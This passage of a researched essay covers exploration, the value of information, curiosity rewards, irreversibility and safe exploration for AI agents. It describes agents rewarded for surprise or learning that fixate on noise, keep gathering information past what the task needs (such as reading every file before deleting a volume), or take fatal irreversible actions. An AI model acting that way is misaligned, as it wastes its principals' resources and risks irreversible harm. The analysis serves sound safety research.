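1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

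Under random picking, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under random picking gets a weight of 0.19, and one that was half as likely gets 1.9. For any fixed model, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the model's average loss on the population. As before, every example must have some chance of selection, so a learner that always takes the top-scoring example has to add some randomness first.

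### Why removing the bias can make a network worse

Farquhar and colleagues expected models trained with these weights to do better, and for linear regression, which fits a straight line, they did. The learner had picked unusual points, which pulled the unweighted line toward them. The weighted line came close to a line fitted to the whole pool.

Neural networks with about 80,000 parameters mostly did slightly worse at recognizing images when trained with the weights. This is surprising because the weighted estimates had no bias and sometimes varied less.

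Two biases explain this result. An active learner picks hard examples, so its average loss on them is higher than on the population. But a flexible network also *overfits*, meaning it adapts to the particular examples in its training data, so its loss on them is lower than on new ones. Farquhar and colleagues measured both biases on images of handwritten digits and found that they were similar in size and partly canceled. Correcting only the selection bias therefore left nothing to offset the overfitting bias. A straight line has little room to overfit, so in linear regression almost all of the bias came from selection.

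The measurements fit this account, but they don't show that the two biases will be similar in size elsewhere. On pictures of clothing, the bias from overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so correcting the selection bias could do little good. A network of 80,000 parameters is also tiny by current standards, and the relative sizes of the biases could differ in a large one.

The case for the weights is much stronger when the purpose is to *test* a finished model using a few well-chosen labels. The model has not trained on those labels, so there is no overfitting to offset the selection bias, and an unweighted average would make the model look worse than it is. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 widely cited papers on active learning with images and found that only two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

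### Lenders who see only the loans they made

People and institutions also learn from data that their own choices have filtered. A lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. This is called the *selective labels* problem. It differs from active learning because the lender approves applicants to make a profit rather than to gather information.

Suppose a lender gains $10 on a $100 loan if the borrower repays and loses the $100 otherwise. It breaks even when about 91% of borrowers repay. If it believes that only 71% of people without a credit history would repay, it rejects them all. The true figure might be 95%, but the lender will never find out because it never lends to them. An audit of the loans it did make could still find every forecast accurate. Like the greedy bandit player, the lender discovers only its overestimates, and here the rejected applicants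 also go without loans.

Selective labels can also make a group look too good. Suppose loan officers phone 1,000 applicants without a credit history and approve the 100 who sound most reliable. Of these, 95% repay, while only 70% of the others would have. A program trained on the repayment records will predict 95% for the whole group, because the records don't include what the officers heard. If the lender then uses the program to approve everyone in such a group, it will lose about $20 per loan. Weighting by 1/p won't fix this, because each applicant's chance of approval depended on a phone call that nobody recorded. It wouldn't have helped in the earlier case either, because p was zero and there were no labels to weight.

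The remedy in both cases is to approve some applicants at random, which gathers information but costs money. Suppose the lender that rejects everyone without a credit history thinks there is a 20% chance that their repayment rate is 95% and an 80% chance that it is 65%. It expects to lose about $22 on each trial loan, or $2,200 on 100 of them, which would be enough to tell the two rates apart. If the rate turns out to be 95%, each later loan will earn $4.50 on average. With 10,000 later applicants, the information is worth 0.2 × 10,000 × $4.50 = $9,000, far more than the trial costs. With 2,000, it is worth only $1,800, which is less than the trial costs, so a lender that counts only its own profit will go on rejecting people who might have repaid.

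## What happens when learning itself is rewarded?

A regulator could get a lender to make trial loans by paying it for what it learns. People who build AI agents often do something similar by adding a reward for learning to the reward for the task. This can fix several of the cases where short-sighted agents fail to investigate, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep learning even when that doesn't help with the task.

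### Planners that earn rewards for certainty

An ordinary POMDP rewards the agent according to the state of the world and the action it takes. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the *ρ-POMDP*, in which the reward ρ(b, a) can also depend on the agent's belief b. For example, ρ can be the negative of the belief's entropy, so that the agent gets more reward when it is less uncertain. The Bellman equation stays the same, except that ρ(b, a) replaces the average immediate reward.

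Araya-López and colleagues argue that it can make sense to reward information itself, because designers sometimes separate finding out from acting. The designer of a surveillance robot, for example, may not know what the robot will find or how anyone should react to it. This is their answer to an objection they raise themselves, that information is always a means to some other end and a well-posed problem should reward only that end. They also describe a robot that is searching for a hidden object and has looked everywhere but one room, so it knows where the object is without having seen it. A reward based only on the current state and action can't depend on what the robot believes, so it can't count this as a success.

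Spaan, Veiga and Lima (2015), in *Decision-theoretic Planning under Uncertainty with Information Rewards for Active Cooperative Perception*, get a similar effect with an ordinary POMDP. In their *POMDP-IR* model, the agent also makes predictions and earns a reward when they are right. Suppose it can either name the object's room, gaining 1 if right and losing 9 if wrong, or say nothing. If the likeliest room has probability p, naming it is worth 10p − 9 on average, so the agent should name a room only when it is more than 90% sure. Each reward depends only on the prediction and the true state, so standard solvers can handle the problem.

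*Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) proves that either of the two models can be converted into the other without changing the value of a policy. For example, suppose the agent announces a probability q(s) for each state s, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. Any fixed announcement has expected reward Σₛ b(s) log q(s), which is linear in the belief b. The best announcement is the agent's actual belief, and its expected reward is the negative entropy of that belief. A short menu of announcements therefore approximates negative entropy with a few linear functions, and a longer menu fits it more closely. Solvers for ρ-POMDPs use the same linear functions because they also need a piecewise-linear reward.

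If the agent itself will act on the information, the designer needs neither POMDP-IR nor a ρ-POMDP, because the task's own rewards already encourage the agent to look when looking is worthwhile. If someone else will act on the information and the designer can specify how bad a wrong report would be, POMDP-IR can express that directly. If the designer's target is a measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, a ρ-POMDP is suitable.

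With either model, the designer also has to specify which uncertainty counts. Satsangi and colleagues note that a surveillance system might need to track people's positions but not their velocities. Suppose the system's cameras can see a television that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random every second. If the picture is part of the state, looking at the television removes ten bits of uncertainty every second, while finding a person in one of 16 rooms removes only four bits. Even with a perfect model of the building, a planner rewarded only for reducing entropy would point the cameras at the television instead of looking for people.

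### Does theory fix the weight on information at one?

Most agents also have a task, so designers multiply the information gain by a weight w and add it to the task's reward. They usually find w by trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that designers don't have to tune w, because *active inference* fixes it at 1.

Active inference is a theory of brains and behavior that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An agent that follows it chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, this quantity is

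the average of ln p\*(outcome) + the expected information gain

Here p\* is a probability distribution that represents the agent's preferences, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it prefers. Both terms are in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). Neither term has a coefficient, so the weight on information gain is 1.

Cooper and Velasquez apply this to agents that can pay for observations and then commit to an answer. The value of observing is

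−cost + information gain + the average value of the best next action

and the value of committing is the expected reward. They prove that this agent behaves exactly like a ρ-POMDP planner whose belief reward is the information gain, with a weight of 1.

They compared it with a planner that looked equally far ahead but got no bonus. In a diagnosis task with four conditions and two tests, the bonus raised the success rate from 89.2% to 97.1% and also raised the average reward. On an 8-by-8 grid with a hidden target, it raised the success rate from 2.5% to 66.5%. Both planners looked only two steps ahead on the grid, and two noisy scans reveal little about which of the 64 squares holds the target. In an earlier run, the planner without the bonus never scanned and just guessed. The bonus makes up for a short planning horizon here, as it did in Pokharel's Long Hallway.

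The bonus lowered the agent's reward in a simpler task with two states. Each observation is right 75% of the time and reduces the reward by 0.1. A right answer adds 1, and a wrong one subtracts 1. With the bonus, the agent made 5.55 observations on average instead of 3.22. It answered correctly 97.1% of the time instead of 90.5%, but its average reward was 0.39 instead of 0.49. The lead, as in the tiger problem, is how many more observations favor one state than the other. The agent with the bonus waited for a lead of three, when two was best.

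This task also provides a simple test of the claim. Multiplying every reward and cost by ten shouldn't change a sensible agent's behavior, any more than counting money in dimes instead of dollars should. But information gain is measured in nats, so it stays the same and has less influence relative to the larger rewards and costs. The table shows what an agent that gives information gain a weight of 1 does in this task, with no limit on how far ahead it can plan.

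| Unit of money | Right answer, wrong answer, cost of looking | Lead the agent waits for | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-dollar bills | +0.1, −0.1, 0.01 | 5 | $0 |
| Dollars | +1, −1, 0.1 | 3 | $0.37 |
| Dimes | +10, −10, 1 | 2 | $0.48 |

Without the bonus, an agent waits for a lead of two and earns $0.48 in every row. With the bonus, the agent that measures money in units of ten dollars spends all its expected winnings on looking.

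The theory itself avoids this problem because its preferences are logarithms of probabilities, which are already in nats. Cooper and Velasquez instead enter the rewards directly, to avoid having to calibrate a preference distribution. But in the theory, that calibration determines how much reward counts relative to information. Without it, the weighting depends on the units in which the rewards are expressed. A designer who did calibrate the preferences would still be tuning the weighting, by choosing the probabilities. Giving a reward a preferred probability of 0.998 and a loss 0.001 makes the difference between them 6.9 nats. With 0.9 and 0.05, the difference is 2.9 nats, so information counts for more than twice as much relative to it.

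Cooper and Velasquez's wider results are mixed too. They report that any weight between 0.5 and 2 gives nearly the same reward in their main tasks. But in 100 randomly generated two-state problems, a weight of 1 came close to the best reward in only 9% of cases with one step of lookahead and 32% with three. In a simulated inspection of eight components, it raised accuracy from 73.0% to 87.9% but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60.

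They also derive a formula for the smallest weight at which an agent that plans one step ahead will observe at all, but the values they print don't follow from it. For the two-state task they print +0.60, which would mean the agent needs a bonus before it observes. Their formula gives −3.06, so the agent should observe without a bonus, as the one-step agent did in their experiment. For the tiger problem they print −5.04, but the formula gives about −139. Even a correct threshold for starting to observe wouldn't show that an agent with a weight of 1 will stop at the right time.

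Other work on active inference calculates the weight instead of fixing it. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) requires the agent to expect at least a certain amount of information, then finds the weight that achieves this. The weight is 0 if the agent would learn enough anyway, and it rises to a preset cap if no plan can provide the required amount. Expected free energy is the special case where the weight is 1. Kouw sets the required amount equal to the entropy of the preferred outcomes, so nobody has to tune it. Oddly, this means that an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes must learn the most, because its preferences have the highest entropy, even though it has the least use for what it learns.

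### Curiosity as prediction error

All of these planners know how their world works. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent usually starts without that knowledge and learns by trial and error. If rewards are rare, it may try thousands of actions without any sign of which were good. Designers therefore often add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent calculates for itself:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

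where β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces the best-known version to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The agent trains a *world model*, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The agent's intrinsic reward is the size of the model's error. The agent soon gets no reward for walking the same corridor again, but it gets a large reward in a new room until the model has learned what is there.

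*Random network distillation*, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty instead and doesn't need to predict what happens next:

1. A neural network with random, fixed weights turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A second network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers.
3. The intrinsic reward is the second network's error.

The second network does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the agent earns more reward in places it hasn't seen. Burda and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must make many correct moves before scoring. It was the first method to beat the average human score on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

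In another study from 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. No model can predict a random channel, so the prediction error never went away, and agents rewarded for this error took much longer to find the exit. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise that is present in the world from noise that the agent can trigger, as it can with a remote control.

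### Surprise never runs out, but learning does

To see what goes wrong, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely. The agent's *surprise* at a toss, a common measure of prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result. The table assumes that half of the tosses so far were heads.

| Tosses seen | Surprise at the next toss (nats) | Expected information gain about the bias (nats) |
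|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

After n tosses, the information gain from the next toss is about 1/(2n) nats, while the surprise stays at ln 2. Over a million tosses, an agent rewarded for surprise collects about 693,000 nats, and one rewarded for learning about the coin's bias collects about 6.5.

The difference between the two columns is irreducible uncertainty, which BALD subtracts when it chooses examples to label. A reward based on prediction error doesn't subtract it, so the agent gets as much reward for errors caused by randomness as for errors it could learn to avoid.

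Random network distillation would soon stop rewarding an agent for watching coin flips, because a coin has only two faces. It would keep rewarding an agent for watching static on a screen, because almost every picture is new. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in a four-room maze. In one room, the agent's observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step. An agent that used random network distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent without a novelty reward, and it kept doing so after it had found the goal. It visited 91% of all the combinations of position and noise, compared with 36% for the other agent.

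The rival heads for places that its learned representation treats as similar to the goal. When it doesn't find the goal in a place, that place comes to look less similar, so the agent moves on. This works only if someone can specify the goal in advance. If the goal doesn't exist, the agent eventually rules out the whole maze and wanders at random. The noise also lowered success rates less than the time spent in the noisy room suggests, by about 11% with random network distillation and about 8% with the rival.

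### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's other 1991 proposal was to reward the *improvement* in the model's predictions. A model doesn't get better at predicting static, so the agent should get no reward for watching it. But improvement is hard to measure. An agent can compare its error on one observation before and after a training step, but a single comparison is very noisy.

Hou and colleagues average out the noise with a method called *learning-progress monitoring*, in which a second network learns to predict the typical error of the world model's previous version in a given situation. The reward is the logarithm of that expected error minus the logarithm of the current model's actual error. In a test with handwritten digits, the reward fell to zero after about 150 steps for both predictable and random images. An earlier method that tries to estimate and subtract the noise took about 400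 steps and gave higher rewards for the random images in the meantime.

Learning-progress monitoring also did well in mazes and Atari games with added noise, but it isn't always the best choice when there is no noise. In a noise-free task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, four of the six other methods explored more of the possible positions and speeds. The best of them covered 91%, compared with 77% for learning-progress monitoring. When the researchers added an action that produced random observations, learning-progress monitoring covered the most, at 67%, while a method based on prediction error fell from 91% to 13%.

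A deeper weakness is that a model may need hundreds of examples before its predictions improve at all. Until then, the examples look like static and earn no reward. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. But the proof sets no upper limit, so the reward could still be much too high for some observations.

Bhaskara and Wang start from the broader aim of reducing the model's total error on everything the agent has experienced. Calculating this directly would mean retesting the model on the agent's whole history at every step. They show that if the agent doesn't discount the future, the total reduces to one term per step, which is the model's current error minus the error that will remain when it has finished learning. Suppose the current error is 1 for both a lock with a fixed code and a noisy television.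 The error will fall to 0 for the lock but stay at 1 for the television, so the reward is 1 for the lock and 0 for the television. Schmidhuber's first reward amounts to assuming that the final error is always 0, and his second estimates it as the error after one more training step.

The final error isn't available in advance, so another network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the errors that remain just after each update. Early on, these are large even for things the model could learn, so the critic's estimates for those things can be too high, as if they were noise. Bhaskara and Wang expect the estimates to improve quickly, because predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting the next observation. In their experiments, which used only a small, simple grid world, the method did better than prediction error, visit counts and random network distillation.

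Noise is also hard to tell from change. If a sensor's reading jumps around, the sensor may be noisy, or the thing it measures may have changed, in which case the agent has something new to learn. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) simulates agents that choose among options with both kinds of variation. An agent that can't represent noise attributes it to change and explores the noisy options 2.6 times as often as an agent that can represent both.

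Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, estimate information gain more directly, from the disagreement among several world models trained on the same data, much as BALD does. On pure noise the models all come to predict the same average, so the disagreement fades. Their reward, *conditional information gain*, also avoids paying twice for one discovery:

log(disagreement + noise − the disagreement that earlier steps of the plan already explain)

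Suppose the disagreement at a junction is 1 and the noise is 0.1. The number in brackets is 1.1 on the first visit in a plan and about 0.19 on the second, so the agent does better to plan a route to another uncertain place.

In one maze with many rooms, this agent succeeded about ten times as often as one that used the same set of models but scored each step separately. But in another maze, a method that rewards visiting a wide spread of states had about twice as many successes as this agent. The agent also relies on its models disagreeing about what they haven't yet learned. If they all confidently make the same wrong prediction, the agent gets no reward for checking it, which is the same problem as with Dasgupta and Hsu's learner that never asked about the second group. The agent also assumes the same noise level everywhere, so if the noise varies, that level will be too low in some places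 and too high in others.

### Why a perfect learning reward doesn't stop on time

Suppose researchers solved all of these problems and built an agent that measured its information gain exactly. It would eventually stop watching static, but it would keep learning after its task no longer needed the information.

In the earlier example of a coin with unknown bias, suppose the agent must guess one future toss. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 0.001 for each practice toss. After 18 heads in 20 tosses, it should guess heads, and the probability that the coin favors tails is about one in 9,000. Even knowing the bias exactly would now be worth less than 0.0001, so the agent should stop. But the next toss still provides about 0.02 nats of information about the bias. If the agent is also rewarded for information gain, with a weight of 1, it keeps tossing until the information gain falls below 0.001.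 It makes nearly 480 more tosses and loses almost 0.48, about half of what it could win.

Each toss in this example teaches the agent something about the bias, so noise is not the problem. The agent errs by judging whether another toss is worthwhile from the information gain instead of the value of the information. Richer environments make the problem worse. An agent deciding whether to delete an unclaimed storage volume could read every file on it and learn something from each, long after establishing that no service used the volume.

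People's behavior in games hints at the same mismatch. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) found that players who visited a wider variety of states achieved more, as did players who had more control over what happened next. The paper suggests that information gain may track success less well because a player can gain a lot of information by trying many actions in every situation, even though most do nothing.

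Designers can reduce β over time so that the agent eventually stops, but the timing then has no connection to what the task needs. They could instead reward only information that might still change the agent's choice, and scale the reward to the stakes. That reward is the value of information, and calculating it requires the knowledge of the task that a learning reward was supposed to make unnecessary. A learning reward makes more sense when there isn't a task yet, for example when an agent explores in order to train a world model for later use. Even then, the reward doesn't account for danger. In a grid-world experiment in *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025), the agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often died by slipping on ice into lava.

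### The agent in the dark room

An agent that *avoids* surprise has the opposite problem. In Friston's theory, living things act to keep their surprise low over time. Critics raised the *dark-room problem*, asking why living things don't all find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing would ever surprise them.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects to eat would find an empty room more and more surprising as it got hungrier. In Kouw's experiments, for example, an artificial agent has preferred probabilities of 0.998 for a reward, 0.001 for a loss and 0.001 for nothing. Each step in which nothing happens therefore scores −6.9 nats, compared with almost 0 for a reward, so the agent has a strong reason to leave the room.

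The reply works only because of the agent's preferences, which someone has to choose. The preferences also don't make the agent investigate. Kouw shows that extending the ordinary definition of free energy to future observations cancels the term that rewards information, leaving only the preferences. His planner compares fixed sequences of moves, in which nothing the agent sees can change what it does next. Without a separate reward for information, such a planner might leave the dark room to look for food, but it would assign no value to stopping to read a sign that said where the food was.

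One agent in Mantiuk and colleagues' experiment behaved much like the one in the dark room. It was rewarded only for *empowerment*, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what happens next. It started in a corner whose exit led past lava, and in the simpler of the two simulations it never left its starting square. An agent rewarded for the sum of empowerment and information gain explored most of the grid and discovered more places per death than an agent with either reward alone.

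## How does irreversibility change the case for checking first?

An act that nobody can undo has a drawback beyond its direct effects, because the agent can't use what it learns later. An agent that slips into lava learns what lava does but can never use that knowledge. Someone who drains a marsh and then learns its value is in much the same position.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher analyzed this cost for the development of wild land, and the cost became known as *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry independently described the same effect that year and called it the *irreversibility effect*.

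### The same odds, in the opposite order

Suppose a town could drain a marsh to make a farm. The farm would either gain 5 in each of two periods, with probability 0.6, or lose 5 in each, with probability 0.4. The town will learn which after the first period, whether or not it has drained the marsh.

Suppose the town can restore the marsh for free. Draining now earns 1 on average in the first period. In the second, the town keeps the farm only if it is profitable, which earns 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average, for a total of 4. Waiting earns nothing in the first period and 3 in the second, so the town should drain now and learn while farming.

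If the town can't restore the marsh, draining now earns 1 in each period, or 2 in total. Waiting is still worth 3, so in this case the town should learn first.

| Situation | Drain now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The town can restore the marsh for free | 4 | 3 |
| Restoring it costs 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| The town can't restore it | 2 | 3 |
| The town can't restore it, and the truth never comes out | 2 | 1 |

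The last row shows why irreversibility alone is no reason to wait. Guidance from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also states that delay has this kind of value only if there is an opportunity to learn more.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula. Quasi-option value is

the average of the larger second-period benefit − the larger of the average second-period benefits

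where the two benefits are those of developing and of preserving. In the example this is 3 − 1 = 2. It is the value of information again, on the condition that the town has not yet drained the marsh. If the town has drained it for good, the same news is worth nothing.

An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average will value draining at 2 and waiting at 1, and so will choose to drain. Fisher admits to having done this. Subtracting the quasi-option value of 2 from the value of draining corrects the mistake.

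Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment uses a different measure, the value of being able to postpone. In the example, this value is only 1, the difference between 3 with the option to wait and 2 without it. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, but his derivation relies on a cancellation that holds only if waiting is best even without the news. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if one preserves, from Dixit and Pindyck's measure, which is the net value of preserving. The two measures differ by 1 in the example because the town forgoes a first-period profit of 1 by waiting.

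The town should still drain a marsh it can't restore if the odds are good enough, but the break-even probability of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. For the town, deferring costs 1 and the information saves 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it should wait.

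The second row of the table shows that reversibility is a matter of degree. If restoring the marsh costs less than 2.5, the town should drain now. A backup similarly weakens the case for checking before deleting a storage volume, because a mistake would then require a restore instead of causing a permanent loss.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and so every loss is in a sense irreversible. The town that waits never gets back its first-period profit either. Quasi-option value avoids this problem because it depends only on which later choices an act rules out and how much the news would have improved them. Caution can also rule out choices, since a town that spends heavily on a flood barrier can't recover the money if the sea doesn't rise.

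### Learning doesn't always favor caution

Most choices are matters of degree. The town could drain a third of the marsh, and the prospect of learning more might affect how much it drains. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether an agent that expects better information should always keep more options open. If the choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information can only weaken the case for the irreversible act, but if the agent can choose how much to do, that prospect doesn't always favor keeping more options open.

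Epstein's condition concerns the value of keeping a little more flexibility, such as one more acre of marsh. That value depends on what the agent will believe when it chooses again, and better information makes this later belief more variable. If the value is a convex function of the belief, better information raises the average value, by Jensen's inequality, so the agent should keep more flexibility. If the function is concave, the agent should keep less, and if it is neither, the effect can go either way.

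In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. Leaving an extra acre unpaved has value only if the planner won't later want to pave it. That value can't fall below zero, so the function is convex and the planner should pave less when better information is coming.

The result reverses in another example. A person spends their wealth over three periods and cannot undo any spending. Savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain one later, and the person may learn something about the later return before choosing second-period spending. The person's *relative risk aversion* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. Epstein proves that better information raises first-period saving if this number is below 1 and lowers it if above 1.

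Suppose a person values spending equally in each of three periods. Their savings earn nothing between the first two periods, then either quadruple or shrink to a quarter by the third, with equal probability.

| Relative risk aversion | Saved at first, if the person learns the return too late | Saved at first, if the person learns it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
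| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The person in the bottom row spends more in the first period because the news will make the future less dangerous. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what the marsh example suggests. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the cautious result holds more widely than economists had thought, and in particular whenever information is worth more to an agent that has kept more flexibility. In the bottom row, information is worth less to a person who has saved more, because large savings make it easier to do without the news.

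### When only acting can teach

The town learned whether the farm would pay by waiting. Often nobody learns anything until someone acts, and then waiting has no quasi-option value. Suppose the town could find out about the farm only by draining, and could never restore the marsh. Draining all of it would be worth 2, and waiting would be worth 1. The town would do better to drain a tenth of the marsh first. If gains and losses are proportional to area, this earns 0.1 on average in the first period. In the second period, the town drains the rest if the farm pays, which adds 3 on average. If the farm doesn't pay, the town loses 0.5 on the tenth it can't restore, which subtracts 0.2 on average. The total is 2.9, nearly as much as when the town could learn by waiting.

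Some actions can't be tried on a small scale first. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without prior knowledge can't tell which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because it can always return to an earlier state or because someone resets it.

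Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. They consider *strong asymptotic optimality*, a standard for agents whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent meets it if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from its current position. This sounds modest, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any policy could there.

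Even so, the standard forces the agent to try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to perform some sequence of actions, such as walking off a ledge, but gives up after n tries.
2. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the real one, except that try number n + 1 brings the maximum reward forever. This world is computable too, so the agent must eventually do well in it.
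3. The agent never makes try n + 1, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world it therefore keeps passing up the maximum reward, and its results never approach the best possible. This contradicts the standard, so the agent can't have given up.
5. If the sequence destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives N tries with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero. When ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%.

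An agent escapes this only if it eventually runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world almost always has some means of destroying itself. They note that mental hospitals worry even about pens. Step 4 requires that the real world not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since otherwise the agent could ignore the imagined world. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that match the best policy only on average over time. The agents affected include one that uses posterior sampling and two that explore for information gain.

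The theorem sets no date for the disaster. The trouble comes from requiring an agent to do well in *every* computable world, even one as improbable and absurd as the world in step 2. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives such worlds little weight and can stop exploring. In an example from the paper, a safe action always pays 1/2. A second action either never pays, which has probability 1/2 at the start, or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a try at step 100 pays nothing, the chance that the action will ever pay is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should stop for good.

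One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. He was right not to test it. But an agent that avoids such tests has no guarantee of finding the best action, and its safety depends on the probabilities it starts with. If it badly underestimates the danger of a ledge, it may still walk off.

### Borrowing someone else's experience

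Research on *safe exploration* studies how agents can learn without fatal mistakes. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

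In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. An agent called Mentee could hand control to a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did so on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy, since it may never discover something its mentor doesn't do. Its own actions may also be unsafe if it draws the wrong lesson from what it has seen. It would be better to have the mentor veto dangerous actions if the mentor could recognize all of them in advance. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they might not recognize the danger if an agent proposed one.

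Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. It then asks when nothing in its experience resembles the present situation, and both its rate of asking and its total added risk of catastrophe approach zero.

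The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible changes. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The guarantee also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar.

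### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. They prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, unless a mentor chooses the action. The designers don't need to define the event or even think of it.

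The proof mirrors step 2 of the theorem on exploration, where the imagined possibility of very high reward forces the optimal agent to try everything. Here, one of the agent's models matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, this model fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account, which stops the agent from trying anything new.

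The required pessimism can be extreme. The bound on the chance of failure is 1 − β divided by the initial probability of the model that contains the hell. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the bound at 1% requires β to be 0.99999999. The agent can also be computed only with very simple models. It avoids unprecedented successes as well as unprecedented disasters, so it needs a mentor to show it anything new. It can still improve on the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

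### Exploring in simulation, and in small steps

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that has an agent explore boldly in a simulator but act cautiously in the real world. The agent starts with a policy that is safe but not very good. Before each real action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if the agent takes the action and then switches to the safe policy. If the total is within a budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise, it switches to the safe policy immediately. With a budget of 10 and harm of 6 so far, the agent would take an action with an estimate of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5.

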